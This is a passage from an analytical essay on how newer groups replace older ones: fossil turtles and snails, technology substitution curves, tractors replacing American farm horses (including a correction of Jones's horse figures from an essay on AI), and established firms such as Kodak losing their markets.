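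Turtles are Rosenzweig and McCord's main example. Early turtles could not bend their necks to protect their heads inside their shells. Turtles that could replaced them four or five times in different parts of the world, in Eurasia as early as the Cretaceous and in mainland Australia as recently as the Pleistocene. The newer turtles folded their necks sideways in the southern continents and into an S-shape in the north. Each replacement took millions of years, and much of the North American one came in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

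*The roles of mass extinction and biotic interaction in large-scale replacements* (Roy, 1996) compares two related families of sea snails, the strombids and the older aporrhaids. Strombids flee from predators at about 67 centimetres a minute, compared with 14 for aporrhaids. Roy argues that predators hunting both would take more of the slower family, so strombids could gain without attacking aporrhaids or eating their food. Yet strombids remained few for more than 20 million years while aporrhaids were diverse and widespread. The end-Cretaceous extinction then removed about 76 per cent of aporrhaid genera but left strombid diversity unchanged. Strombids diversified rapidly afterwards.

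There were so few strombid genera at the time that their survival may have been luck. Stronger evidence for a lasting advantage comes from quieter periods, when strombids continued to replace aporrhaids by producing new genera faster, without a corresponding rise in aporrhaid extinction rates. Four aporrhaid species survive today, mainly in the cooler waters of the Atlantic, while strombids live in warm, shallow water.

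Brachiopods fit the idea less well. Guo and colleagues found that they diversified again within a few million years, but they should have stayed rare if bivalves had taken over the vacant places and kept them. *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* puts about 30 million years between the first dinosaurs and the first ecosystems they dominated. Researchers still disagree about whether dinosaurs outcompeted their rivals or spread after those rivals had declined.

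### How often new families displaced old ones

Benton and Storrs, in *Replacement events among tetrapods*, complained that palaeontologists had often explained large replacements by assuming progress instead of testing the idea with numbers. They added that others had probably looked for non-competitive explanations in the same way.

The University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families* describes how Michael Benton sorted 840 families of tetrapods by region and way of life. Tetrapods are the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, including amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Sorting them let him check whether a new family appeared where an older one with the same habitat and diet was declining. Most families appear to have arisen without replacing an older one in this way. The number of families grew largely as tetrapods spread into new habitats and new diets.

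Benton included families whether or not they had a well-known rival, so his count avoids much of the bias towards famous cases of displacement. The count is coarse, however, because a family can contain many species, and competition among them may never show up in the family's dates. It also concerns how families began. A family that arose in an empty habitat could still take over its neighbours' places later, as they fell vacant, so Benton's result does not contradict incumbent replacement. But it is evidence against the older belief that better-designed groups usually made room for themselves by driving out their predecessors.

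### Repeated outcomes and coarse dates

The turtle fossil record shows the same kind of contest repeated on several continents over tens of millions of years, which field studies of living invaders can rarely do. The type with the flexible neck won each time, but at widely different dates. Among bryozoans, by contrast, cyclostomes have lost most of their decided contests for 100 million years and still live beside the winners.

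Fossil dates are too coarse to show how a decline unfolded from one generation to the next. The 33 intervals that Lidgard and colleagues used last about 4.6 million years on average, roughly 30,000 times as long as the grey squirrel's takeover in Britain. Guo and colleagues dated many fossils more finely, but they accepted some into their wider data set that they could place only within an 18-million-year stage. A steady decline over 100,000 years, a self-reinforcing collapse within a century and a sudden epidemic would all appear as the same drop from one interval to the next. When a group disappears at a mass extinction, fossils dated this coarsely cannot show whether a competitor had already begun to displace it a few thousand years earlier.

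## Technologies that replaced older ones, and the case of horses and tractors

Sales and production records are dated to the year, so they can show the course of a takeover, which fossils rarely can. Fisher and Pry gathered records of 17 substitutions to test whether the logit of an entrant's market share follows a straight line over time. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reprints the results.

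| Entrant and incumbent | Takeover time, 10 to 90 per cent (years) | Year the entrant reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Synthetic and natural fibres | 58 | 1969 |
| Plastic and natural leather | 57 | 1957 |
| Margarine and butter | 56 | 1957 |
| Electric-arc and open-hearth speciality steel | 47 | 1947 |
| Water-based and oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
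| Open-hearth and Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Sulphate and tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 |
| Titanium and lead-zinc paint pigments | 26 | 1949 |
| Plastic and hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 |
| Plastic and other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 |
| Organic and inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Synthetic and natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 |
| Plastic and metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen and open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
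| Detergent and soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 |
| Detergent and soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 |

To put all 17 on one graph, Fisher and Pry measured time from each substitution's own midpoint, t₀, in units of half its own takeover time, tₛ:

T = 2(t − t₀)/tₛ

Every substitution that follows a logit line then falls on the same line, ln(f/(1 − f)) = 2.2·T, whether it took eight years or fifty-eight. The graph therefore tests only the shape of the takeovers, not their speed. Most of the points lie close to the line. The main exception is synthetic rubber, which departed from it during the Second World War because of a large effort to promote synthetic rubber as a substitute.

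A logit scale makes the fit look better than it is. On a graph that runs from 1 to 99 per cent, an error of ten percentage points near the middle takes up only about 4 per cent of the height. Most of the takeover times are also partly forecasts, because the fitted lines show ten of the 17 entrants reaching 90 per cent only after 1971, when the paper appeared. The list contains no entrant that gained a few per cent of a market and then failed.

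Substitutions that occurred in more than one country are more persuasive. Detergents replaced soap in Japan eleven years later than in the United States, but the time they took to do so differed by only six months. This suggests that the advantage came mostly from the product rather than from local conditions. The basic-oxygen furnace also spread along a logistic curve in the Soviet Union, where planners rather than competing firms chose the process.

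Takeover times are harder to explain than the shape of the curve. Margarine took 56 years to take over, but the basic-oxygen furnace took only 10.5, even though steelworks last for decades and might be expected to switch more slowly than households.

### Energy, steel and ships

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, extended the method to longer records and to more than two competitors. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, examined about 300 examples, nearly all from energy, and found a consistently good fit. The examples came from 60 sets of data and often covered the same countries and fuels, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. A good fit is also easier to get because, at any time, the method fits straight lines to all the competitors but one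 and assigns that one the remaining share.

Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, compares the American shares of traditional energy (wood, animal feed, windmills and watermills) and newer sources (coal, oil, gas, hydroelectricity and nuclear power). He puts the newer group's share at 1 per cent in the 1820s and at half shortly before 1900, with little departure from a straight line over 130 years. Individual fuels followed their lines less closely. The shares of coal and oil departed from theirs in the 1940s and 1950s, and some departures lasted more than two decades.

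Steam replaced sail just as slowly. Steamships made up 1 per cent of American merchant tonnage in 1819, and sailing ships remained dominant until the 1880s. If each had half the tonnage in 1885, a logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of 0.07 a year and reaches 90 per cent around 1916. This is consistent with steam's actual share, which was above 90 per cent by the 1920s.

In steelmaking, a large market share gave established processes little protection from newer ones. According to Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, the Bessemer process made almost 90 per cent of American steel by 1880. The open-hearth furnace then displaced it and made more than 90 per cent by the 1950s. Within about two decades, the basic-oxygen furnace took more than half the market and the open-hearth share fell to about a tenth. Nakicenovic thinks the newest process spread so fast partly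 because it resembled the ones it replaced.

These lines describe the past better than they predict the future. Cesare Marchetti used data from before 1940 to calculate oil's share of American energy up to 1970, and came within 1 per cent. But he did this after 1970, when he could choose a method that worked. In 1979, Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast that coal would be phased out fairly rapidly, that natural gas would play a large role, and that solar energy would play a negligible one over the next 50 years. By 1986, Nakicenovic was reporting that American coal and gas had been off their lines for about ten years, and suggesting that they might return. Coal is still one of the world's main fuels and solar power is growing fast, so the forecasts for coal and solar look wrong.

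### Stalled entrants and improving incumbents

Forecasts based on a new technology's early growth can predict its takeover much too early. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that new energy sources often grow very fast at first, while investors fund them on faith, and then slow down at 2 or 3 per cent of the market, when the new industry has to support itself financially. Natural gas kept its early pace up to about 10 per cent, possibly because it could use existing city pipes.

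Other new technologies gain share at first, then slow down or stop spreading. Diesel and other motor ships entered the American merchant fleet in the 1920s, and their share rose sharply during the Second World War. That gain had disappeared by the 1960s, and in 1986 motor ships still held little more than a tenth of the tonnage. The wartime shock raised their share for two decades but did not start a takeover.

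Near the end of a takeover, the incumbent often survives in a few specialized uses. Nakicenovic notes that sailing ships, horses and open cars all kept recreational uses, and suggests leaving these out of the analysis to improve the fit. That is reasonable for measuring how fast an entrant took over the rest of the market, but it would be a mistake in a forecast, because nobody can be sure in advance which uses the incumbent will keep.

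Some new technologies depend on the ones they replace. Early steamships burned so much coal that they had to refuel when crossing oceans, and they could not carry coal economically to the refuelling stations. *The Collier Problem* explains that sailing ships delivered it. Steam could not fully replace sail until engines became more efficient, so for decades the growth of steam also created work for sailing ships.

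In 2016 the management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor built a general explanation on this kind of dependence. They argued that the pace of substitution depends not only on the two technologies but also on whether the parts, supplies and services the entrant needs are ready, and whether better parts and supplies can still raise the incumbent's performance. Substitution is fastest when the entrant has what it needs and the incumbent cannot improve further, and slowest when the entrant lacks something essential and the incumbent can still improve. If the entrant has what it needs but the incumbent keeps improving, the two coexist for a long time. If the entrant lacks something essential and the incumbent has stopped improving, little substitution occurs until the missing element is available, and then the incumbent loses its position quickly.

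The last combination is the most dangerous for an incumbent, which may mistake its rival's delay for its own strength. Adner and Kapoor tested the idea on ten technology changes between 1972 and 2009 in the machines that print circuits onto computer chips, and found strong support for it. The evidence is narrow, since all ten cases come from one industry with expert buyers, but the idea helps explain why durability alone predicts the pace of replacement so poorly.

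Makers of an old technology may also improve it because a new one threatens them. Historians of technology call this the *sailing ship effect*. In *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil simulated buyers who differ in how much value for money they demand and how much information they need before they buy. They found that a burst of improvement in the old technology can delay a takeover. In the simulation, sales of the old product also fell suddenly when the new one took off, a pattern they say also appears in records for memory chips and for videocassettes after DVDs arrived. Smooth curves of total adoption hide this drop because sales fall while most households still own the old product.

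### Horses in the cities

Engines replaced American horses first on the roads and then on farms. Four motor vehicles were in use in the United States in 1895. Nakicenovic compared registered cars with non-farm horses and mules, and found that cars reached 1 per cent of the total shortly after 1900, half in 1917, and nearly all by 1930. This corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about 0.29 a year. He counted each animal as one vehicle, although many wagons needed two animals, so the dates are approximate.

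Production shifted from horse-drawn carriages to cars before use did. Factories made as many cars as carriages in 1914, three years before cars made up half of the vehicles in use. By 1924 they made almost nothing but cars, about six years before cars had fully replaced carriages on the roads.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then to 380,000 in 1925. The number fell by 82 per cent in those last five years, which is too fast for old age to explain. If the estimates are right, owners must have sold many city horses to farmers or for slaughter.

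### Tractors on the farms

Farm horses did a wider range of work and were harder to replace. The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and drive machinery by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of crops. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, appeared in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing crops and power the implements it pulled. In 1932 one maker began fitting rubber tyres, which made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

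They estimated how much of the pulling power on American farms came from tractors. The last two columns of the table show the logit test applied to their estimates.

| Year | Tractors' share of pulling power | ln(tractor power/animal power) | Yearly rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | −2.1 | |
| 1930 | 40% | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| 1940 | 65% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 1950 | 88% | 2.0 | 0.14 |
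| 1960 | 97% | 3.4 | 0.14 |

The average slope is 0.14 a year, half the pace at which cars replaced horses on the roads, and corresponds to a takeover time of about 32 years. Tractor power overstates how far tractors replaced horses, because total pulling power more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960 while the cropland harvested hardly changed. The share of farms with a tractor was lower (4 per cent in 1920, 23 per cent in 1940 and 72 per cent in 1959), but it rose in a similar pattern, with the same slow growth in the 1930s.

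The slope was steepest in the 1920s, whereas under tipping it would have increased as tractors spread. In 1930, tractors supplied 16 per cent of pulling power in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi and 56 per cent on the Pacific coast, yet the slope fell during the 1930s in all nine regions of the country. This suggests that an outside cause, the Great Depression, slowed the decline of the horse. Farmers bought fewer tractors, and the few large manufacturers left after a shakeout hardly cut their prices, so tractors became more expensive relative to other goods.

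There was also a feedback, which Olmstead and Rhode measured with figures for the states between 1920 and 1959. A tractor can work more land than a team of horses, and many farmers who bought one then rented or bought more land. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent of them did, adding 139 acres on average. Larger farms in turn had more use for a tractor. To separate the two effects, Olmstead and Rhode estimated two equations together:

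ln(tractor farms/other farms) = 0.80·ln(cropland per farm) + other causes

ln(cropland per farm) = 0.24·ln(tractor farms/other farms) + other causes

Multiplying the coefficients gives the strength of the loop, about 0.19. If cheaper fuel raises the left side of the first equation by 1, larger farms add another 0.19, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.24. The feedback therefore enlarged the effect of each outside change by about a quarter before dying out. The product would have to exceed 1 for tipping to occur. Growth in farm size accounted for about 8 per cent of the spread of tractors, and lower tractor and fuel costs relative to wages for another 22 per cent. Most of the rest was associated with the passage of time, which includes better machines and wider knowledge of them.

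### Breeders gave up before farmers did

The number of working horses and mules on American farms kept growing for about eight years after breeders began to withdraw. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was usually less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. The total number of horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1918, at 26.7 million. The number old enough to work, aged three and over, peaked in 1923, at 20.7 million.

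Olmstead and Rhode explain the breeders' decisions by adapting *Tobin's q*, a ratio economists use for factories and other long-lived assets. It is the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing another one. When q is below 1, buying an existing asset is cheaper than making a new one, so production falls. Their version, "Dobbin's q", is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of rearing a colt to the age of three.

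Suppose a grown horse sells for $90 and a colt costs $120 to rear. Dobbin's q, the ratio of price to rearing cost, is then 0.75, and a breeder loses $30 on each animal. For a farmer who already owns a horse, the rearing cost is already spent, so he can sensibly keep the horse as long as its work is worth more than its feed, its care and the little he could sell it for. When q is low, breeders therefore stop rearing new horses long before farmers get rid of the ones they own.

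To estimate rearing costs, Olmstead and Rhode combined a government survey of 1912 with later prices of hay, grain, labour, land and credit. They then related the breeding rate, b, meaning colts under a year old as a fraction of all horses and mules, to current and earlier values of q:

Δln b(t) = a + β₀·Δln q(t) + β₁·Δln q(t−1) + β₂·Δln q(t−2) + β₃·Δln q(t−3)

Here Δ means the change from one year to the next. Using changes guards against finding a link merely because both series fell over the long run, and the earlier years matter because a colt takes about three years to become a saleable horse. From 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10 per cent fall in q was associated with a fall of roughly 7 to 9 per cent in the breeding rate. q accounted for 44 or 62 per cent of the yearly variation in breeding, depending on how the rearing cost was estimated. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but the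 results show that breeders responded to prices within a few years.

Farmers' purchases changed as quickly. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new power that farms acquired each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Yet in 1930 horses still provided 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms.

Government officials noticed the fall in births but concluded that horses would run short. An article from the Department of Agriculture in the mid-1920s carried the headline "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". In 1931 the department calculated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd. The calculation was correct, but a shortage would have followed only if farmers had still wanted that many horses. The price of horses, which had been falling, was the better guide to demand.

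Low breeding alone was not a reliable sign of displacement either. Breeding had also dropped in the mid-1890s after horse prices fell, but the national herd later grew to its peak. By 1910 the Atlantic and Gulf states bred too few horses to replace their own, but this was because they bought them from Missouri and its neighbours. The fall after 1915 was different because it was national and lasting, and a rival technology was taking most of the new investment.

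### How cheap horses hid the tractor's advantage

Demand for horses fell faster than their number could, so their price dropped. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half as much as in 1915. Tractors also made feed cheaper by raising farm output, which lowered crop prices. Tractors thus reduced both main costs of using horses, and farmers who compared the two often found that neither was clearly better.

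Economic historians later made the same comparison and also found only small cost differences between horses and tractors, which seemed to explain why the two coexisted for decades. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these historians mistook a temporary balance for a lasting one. Horses were competitive only at prices too low to cover the cost of breeding more of them. Counting the full cost of rearing each horse would have shown that tractors gained the cost advantage earlier.

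This weakens Peterka's method, described earlier, of calculating an entrant's advantage from the difference in costs. The method works if it compares what each side would spend to add new capacity. If the incumbent's costs are instead market prices that have already fallen in response to the entrant, the calculated advantage can be close to zero even while the entrant is displacing the incumbent.

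The spread of tractors in one region also lowered the price of horses in others. In 1925 only 1.3 per cent of farms in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi had a tractor, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920, as northern farms and cities disposed of their animals. California dealers for the tractor maker Caterpillar took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South so that the animals would not compete with tractors locally. Cheap horses gave southern farmers less reason to buy tractors just as models suited to cotton came on sale. The South was also slow to adopt tractors for other reasons, including its small farms and the need to keep workers on hand for the cotton harvest.

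Many farmers used both horses and tractors, often as a stage in switching from one to the other. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules, mostly because tractors could not yet do every job. By 1954, tractor farms without horses or mules outnumbered those that still had them by almost two to one.

### How the horses left

Most horses stayed on farms until they died, and were not replaced. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives federal figures for 1940, when the number on farms fell by 314,000 and inspected slaughterhouses killed about 19,000 for animal food, equal to 6 per cent of the fall. Those 19,000 were an even smaller share of all the animals that left farms, because new colts had offset many of the deaths. Slaughterhouses without federal inspection would add some animals to the count. Olmstead and Rhode think that farmers' attachment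 to their horses limited the number slaughtered and so slowed the changeover.

Slaughter became more important later, averaging about 40 per cent of the yearly fall in numbers between 1948 and 1958. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Even then, much of the decline came from animals that breeders did not replace.

As tractors replaced horses and mules, the herd aged. The average animal was about nine years old in 1923 and more than twelve and a half in 1935. Births recovered a little during the Depression, when tractor sales slumped, but after 1943 the average age rose again. Csorba's figures show that the herd shrank by 2.6 per cent in 1941, 8.8 per cent in 1947 and 12.6 per cent in 1952. The logit line for pulling power was almost equally steep in the 1940s and the 1950s, so the tractor's advantage was not growing much. An ageing herd with few colts, and more frequent slaughter,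 would still make horse numbers fall faster, which looks like tipping on a graph.

Horses also did less work than their numbers suggest. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days in the year. The animals mostly pulled light equipment such as planters and cultivators. They remained mainly on small cotton and tobacco farms, which had too little land to justify the cost of a tractor. The southern states east of the Mississippi and along the Atlantic had 17 per cent of the country's horses and mules in 1920 and 38 per cent in 1958, although the number of animals there had also fallen.

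Recreational use of horses lasted longer. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, including more than 3.2 million on farms, which was more than farms had in 1960. Horse numbers had recovered, but owners kept almost all of the animals for pleasure rather than for farm work or transport.

### Land that no longer grew feed

A working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915 American horses and mules, on and off farms, used 93 million acres. By 1930 they used 65 million, and by 1960 only 5 million. Most of the roughly 80 million acres of pasture used by farm horses and mules also became available. Farmers used much of this land to grow food and fibre for people, or to feed cattle.

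Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the extra land "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices, which contributed to farmers' distress between the wars and their demands for government support. They do not estimate the size of the effect, and other causes were at work in the same years. Horses had eaten the crops from about a quarter of the harvested cropland, so replacing them removed that demand and increased the amount of farm produce for sale. The fairly smooth switch from horses to tractors could therefore help cause a crisis in the markets for crops and livestock.

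Tractors displaced people as well. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labour by at least 1.7 million workers, equal to 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They also calculate that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms without tractors.

### Did 90 per cent of horses vanish in twenty years?

Jones, whose essay uses horses as a warning about AI, writes that 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The Department of Agriculture's counts, which cover horses and mules on farms, show a fall of only 59 per cent over the same period, from 19.1 million to 7.8 million. Adding city horses would make little difference, since most of them had gone by 1925. According to Csorba, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 44 per cent from 1920 to 1940 and by 46 per cent from 1940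 to 1950.

Jones may have meant horses per person. The American population grew from about 123 million to 151 million in those years, so the fall per person was 67 per cent, still well short of 90. Jones also writes that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after". Counted per person, a fall of that size took until about 1960, which is roughly four decades, while Jones hopes people will get two.

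His account of the cause also needs correction. He describes steam engines that improved by 20 per cent a decade from 1700, with horses unaffected for the first 120 years until engines suddenly matched them. But better engines increased the demand for horses for a long time, because railways and steamships carried goods over long distances and horses took them to and from the stations and harbours. Animal feed reached its highest share of American energy use in the 1880s, well into the railway age. Horses also improved, as selective breeding made farm horses heavier and stronger in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

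Tractors then matched horses one task at a time, first in ploughing and later in cultivating and hauling. Investment, however, changed abruptly. Farms had almost no tractors in 1910, but by the mid-1920s tractors made up most of the new power that farmers bought. The sudden turn that Jones describes came before 1930, while farms still had more than 19 million horses and mules.

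## Firms that lost their markets

Established firms often have the money, engineers and customers to start making the product that displaces theirs, and some of them invented it. An engineer at Kodak, the American film company, built a digital camera in 1975, 37 years before the company went bankrupt. Researchers have studied why such firms still lose their markets, using case histories, models of single industries and employment records that cover most American businesses.

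### Why established firms adapt slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that the routines that help firms survive also make them slow to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that deliver the same thing reliably and can account for their decisions. Firms achieve this with fixed routines, which are then hard to change, a problem Hannan and Freeman called *structural inertia*. Firms do reorganise, but more slowly than their surroundings change, and an old firm that changes a core feature, such as its basic technology, takes on some of the risks a new firm faces. If so, an industry adapts mainly as new firms replace old ones, much as Rosenzweig and McCord proposed for turtles.

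Economists can explain an incumbent's delay without assuming that the firm is rigid. Suppose a new product costs £500 to launch and would sell 100 units at a profit of £8 each. An entrant that launches it gains £300. If 60 of the buyers would otherwise have bought the incumbent's old product, at a profit of £10 each, an incumbent that launches it gives up £600 of old profit and ends £300 worse off. The new product's effect on old sales is called *cannibalisation*, and it gives sensible managers a reason to wait. But if an entrant would take those 60 customers anyway, waiting costs the incumbent £600, while launching first costs it only £300, provided the launch keeps the entrant out. Economists call this motive for launching first *pre-emption*.

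Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these forces among makers of computer hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents were slower to innovate than entrants, despite strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and a substantial cost advantage. Cannibalisation can explain at least 57 per cent of the gap. This figure depends on how the model represents firms' choices, and it was 51 per cent in Igami's 2013 draft. Structural inertia may account for some of the remainder.

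Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, had studied the same industry and blamed managers' attention to their best customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) he compared disk drives to the fruit flies that geneticists study, because new generations of both arrive quickly. Makers repeatedly introduced smaller drives that at first stored less, and the leaders' best customers, who wanted more storage, had little use for them. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them, and later won over the leaders' own customers. Seagate, a leading drive maker, overlooked the value of the 3.5-inch drive and for a time lost its lead.

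Christensen called such products *disruptive*. They are worse by the usual measure but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. In the terms of the earlier models, the entrant begins with a negative advantage and survives in a refuge until it improves. If incumbents delay because of cannibalisation, as in Igami's account, they may be right to do so, but in Christensen's account the delay is a mistake that better management could avoid.

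### Checking the theory of disruption

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on his own examples. They questioned at least one expert on each of the 77 cases in his first two books on the subject, the second written with Michael Raynor, and did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. The table gives the number of cases that fitted each part of the theory.

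| Part of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Cases most often failed to fit the theory because they lacked what Christensen called *overshoot*, improvement beyond what customers need. This condition alone ruled out 60 cases. One expert, asked whether surgery had overshot its patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory, but four or five would have done so by chance if the parts were unrelated, so the result is weak support for the idea that they belong together.

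Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. Someone who cares only whether incumbents lose to rivals they could have responded to may not need overshoot, in which products exceed what customers can use. But Christensen and Raynor made it part of their explanation, since these overserved customers are the ones who accept a cheaper, weaker product.

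Christensen and Raynor chose the 77 cases to illustrate disruption, but in 29 of them the incumbents did not flounder. King (2017) explains in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that "floundered" meant losing a substantial share of the market. In some of the 29, the new product helped the incumbents' business, and in others it served different customers. In 30 of the 77 cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded. Postal services, for example, had little control over their prices or working practices and lacked the skills to run an email business.

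The theory has also produced wrong forecasts. Christensen and a co-author warned that disk-drive makers were neglecting a 1.8-inch format and would suffer for it, but larger drives won the market and manufacturers stopped making the 1.8-inch ones. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray tomography and magnetic resonance imaging improved so fast that ultrasound remained a specialised tool. Both forecasts depended on the entrant improving faster than the incumbent.

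### Other ways to lose

King and Baatartogtokh found three other patterns in the cases. One, present in at least 30 per cent of them, was that entrants outnumbered incumbents. If 5 established firms and 95 new ones each try a different business model, and all are equally good at choosing, the best model will belong to a new firm 95 times in 100. Most of the new firms may fail, but people remember the winner and conclude that incumbents were slow.

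In at least 40 per cent of cases, changing conditions gave larger operations a new advantage. The economics of scale can turn a gradual loss of customers into a sudden failure, even if the rival's share grows at a steady rate. Suppose a bookshop chain has sales of £100 million a year, pays £40 million for buildings and other fixed costs, and spends 55p of each pound of sales on stock and wages. It makes £5 million. If an online rival takes 11 per cent of its sales, the chain loses almost all of its profit. An expert told King and Baatartogtokh that the American chain Borders was in this position. It needed all of its customers, and could not cover its fixed costs once Amazon began to draw them away.

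Old commitments can also make it harder for an incumbent to compete. While trade barriers protected them, American steelmakers agreed to expensive pensions and health care. As Bethlehem Steel shrank, fewer workers had to support more retirees, so each loss of business made the next harder to absorb.

An incumbent that is losing its market may do best to leave it. One expert who had studied how managers respond to new technologies said that firms with suitable skills usually adopted the innovation, while weaker firms took what profit they could from the old market as it declined. Horse breeders made a similar choice when they stopped rearing colts. A firm that chooses not to follow the entrant loses its position, but its managers have not necessarily made a mistake.

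### How often incumbents improve instead

Case histories give little idea of how common displacement is. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) estimated where American productivity growth came from, using records of all private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013. The records show how many people each firm employed but not what it sold, so the researchers inferred innovation from changes in employment.

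Garcia-Macia and colleagues reasoned that when a firm takes over a rival's product, it grows a lot and the rival shrinks a lot, while a firm that improves its own product grows only a little. The records contain many more small changes than they would if such takeovers, which economists call *creative destruction*, produced most growth. The researchers built a model that includes both processes and the invention of entirely new products, and adjusted it to match the records as closely as possible.

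In the growth model from the working paper by Garcia-Macia and colleagues, when fitted to 1983–1993, a typical product improved once every five years, by about 7.5 per cent. The product's owner made the improvement in 69 per cent of cases. Another firm made it and took the product over in the rest: an established firm in 9 per cent of cases, and a firm less than five years old in 22 per cent.

| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
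|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| New firms taking over existing products | 19% | 14% | 16% |
| Incumbents taking over one another's products | 8% | 14% | 7% |
| Entirely new products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Incumbents thus lost products to one another as well as to entrants, and almost as often in the middle decade. The figure in the first row rose because the other sources of growth shrank, not because incumbents were innovating more. Growth from their own improvements was about 1 per cent a year in both the first decade and the last.

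The model does not fit the records closely. In 2003–2013, firms that grew but did not triple in size accounted for 36 per cent of new jobs in the data but only 21 per cent in the model. Garcia-Macia and colleagues think this sort of mismatch, if anything, makes their estimate of creative destruction too high. They had no product data to check this.

*Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020) used the opening, closing and growth of plants instead. It also found that most growth came from incumbents improving their own products. But firms up to five years old produced almost half of all growth, about three times their share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of the employment and produced a tenth of the growth. The two results are compatible if young firms do much of the improving once they have entered. "Incumbent" in these studies therefore often means a firm a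 few years old, so the findings apply less to giants such as Kodak than they first appear to.

### Kodak

Kodak had about 90 per cent of the American film market and 85 per cent of the camera market in 1976, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. It sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film and processing. Fujifilm of Japan took some of its film business in the late 1980s and the 1990s, mainly through marketing and lower prices. Digital camera sales were growing very fast by 1997, but film camera sales kept rising until 2000. By 2005 digital cameras were outselling film cameras. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in early 2012.

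Most of the fall in Kodak's revenue came after 2005. Sales peaked at about $16.0 billion in 1996 and were still about $14.3 billion in 2005, when film was already collapsing, because digital products had replaced much of the lost revenue, though at lower margins. By 2011 sales had fallen to about $6.0 billion, partly because Kodak sold its medical-imaging business in 2007.

Growing digital camera sales were the earliest warning about digital photography, appearing about three years before film-camera sales peaked and well before revenue dropped steeply. Kodak's share of the film market could not have shown this, because digital cameras use no film and a company can keep its whole share of a market that is disappearing. Fujifilm's gains, which came even earlier, did show up in film share, but they signaled competition from a rival that digital photography also threatened.

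King notes that Kodak was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 per cent of the market, and that Christensen had advised on its plan and praised how Kodak carried it out. This is at odds with the common claim that Kodak ignored digital cameras for fear of hurting film, although Cato does report internal resistance of that kind, and a serious push into the mass market only in 2001. Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive, argues that the company had no technical advantage in digital sensors or electronics, and that digital imaging was a small business with narrow margins because customers no longer had to keep buying film. The digital camera market also shrank as people switched to phones, with world shipments peaking in 2010 and sales down 80 per cent by 2019.

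Fujifilm faced the same collapse and survived. It made some digital cameras, but it mainly used its knowledge of chemicals and thin films in other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, with about 5 per cent of that coming from digital cameras. Like Kodak, it lost its position in film, so it survived as a company without successfully defending its market. The comparison supports Shih's view but cannot prove it, because Kodak also had old obligations too large for a small digital business to meet.

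### Nokia

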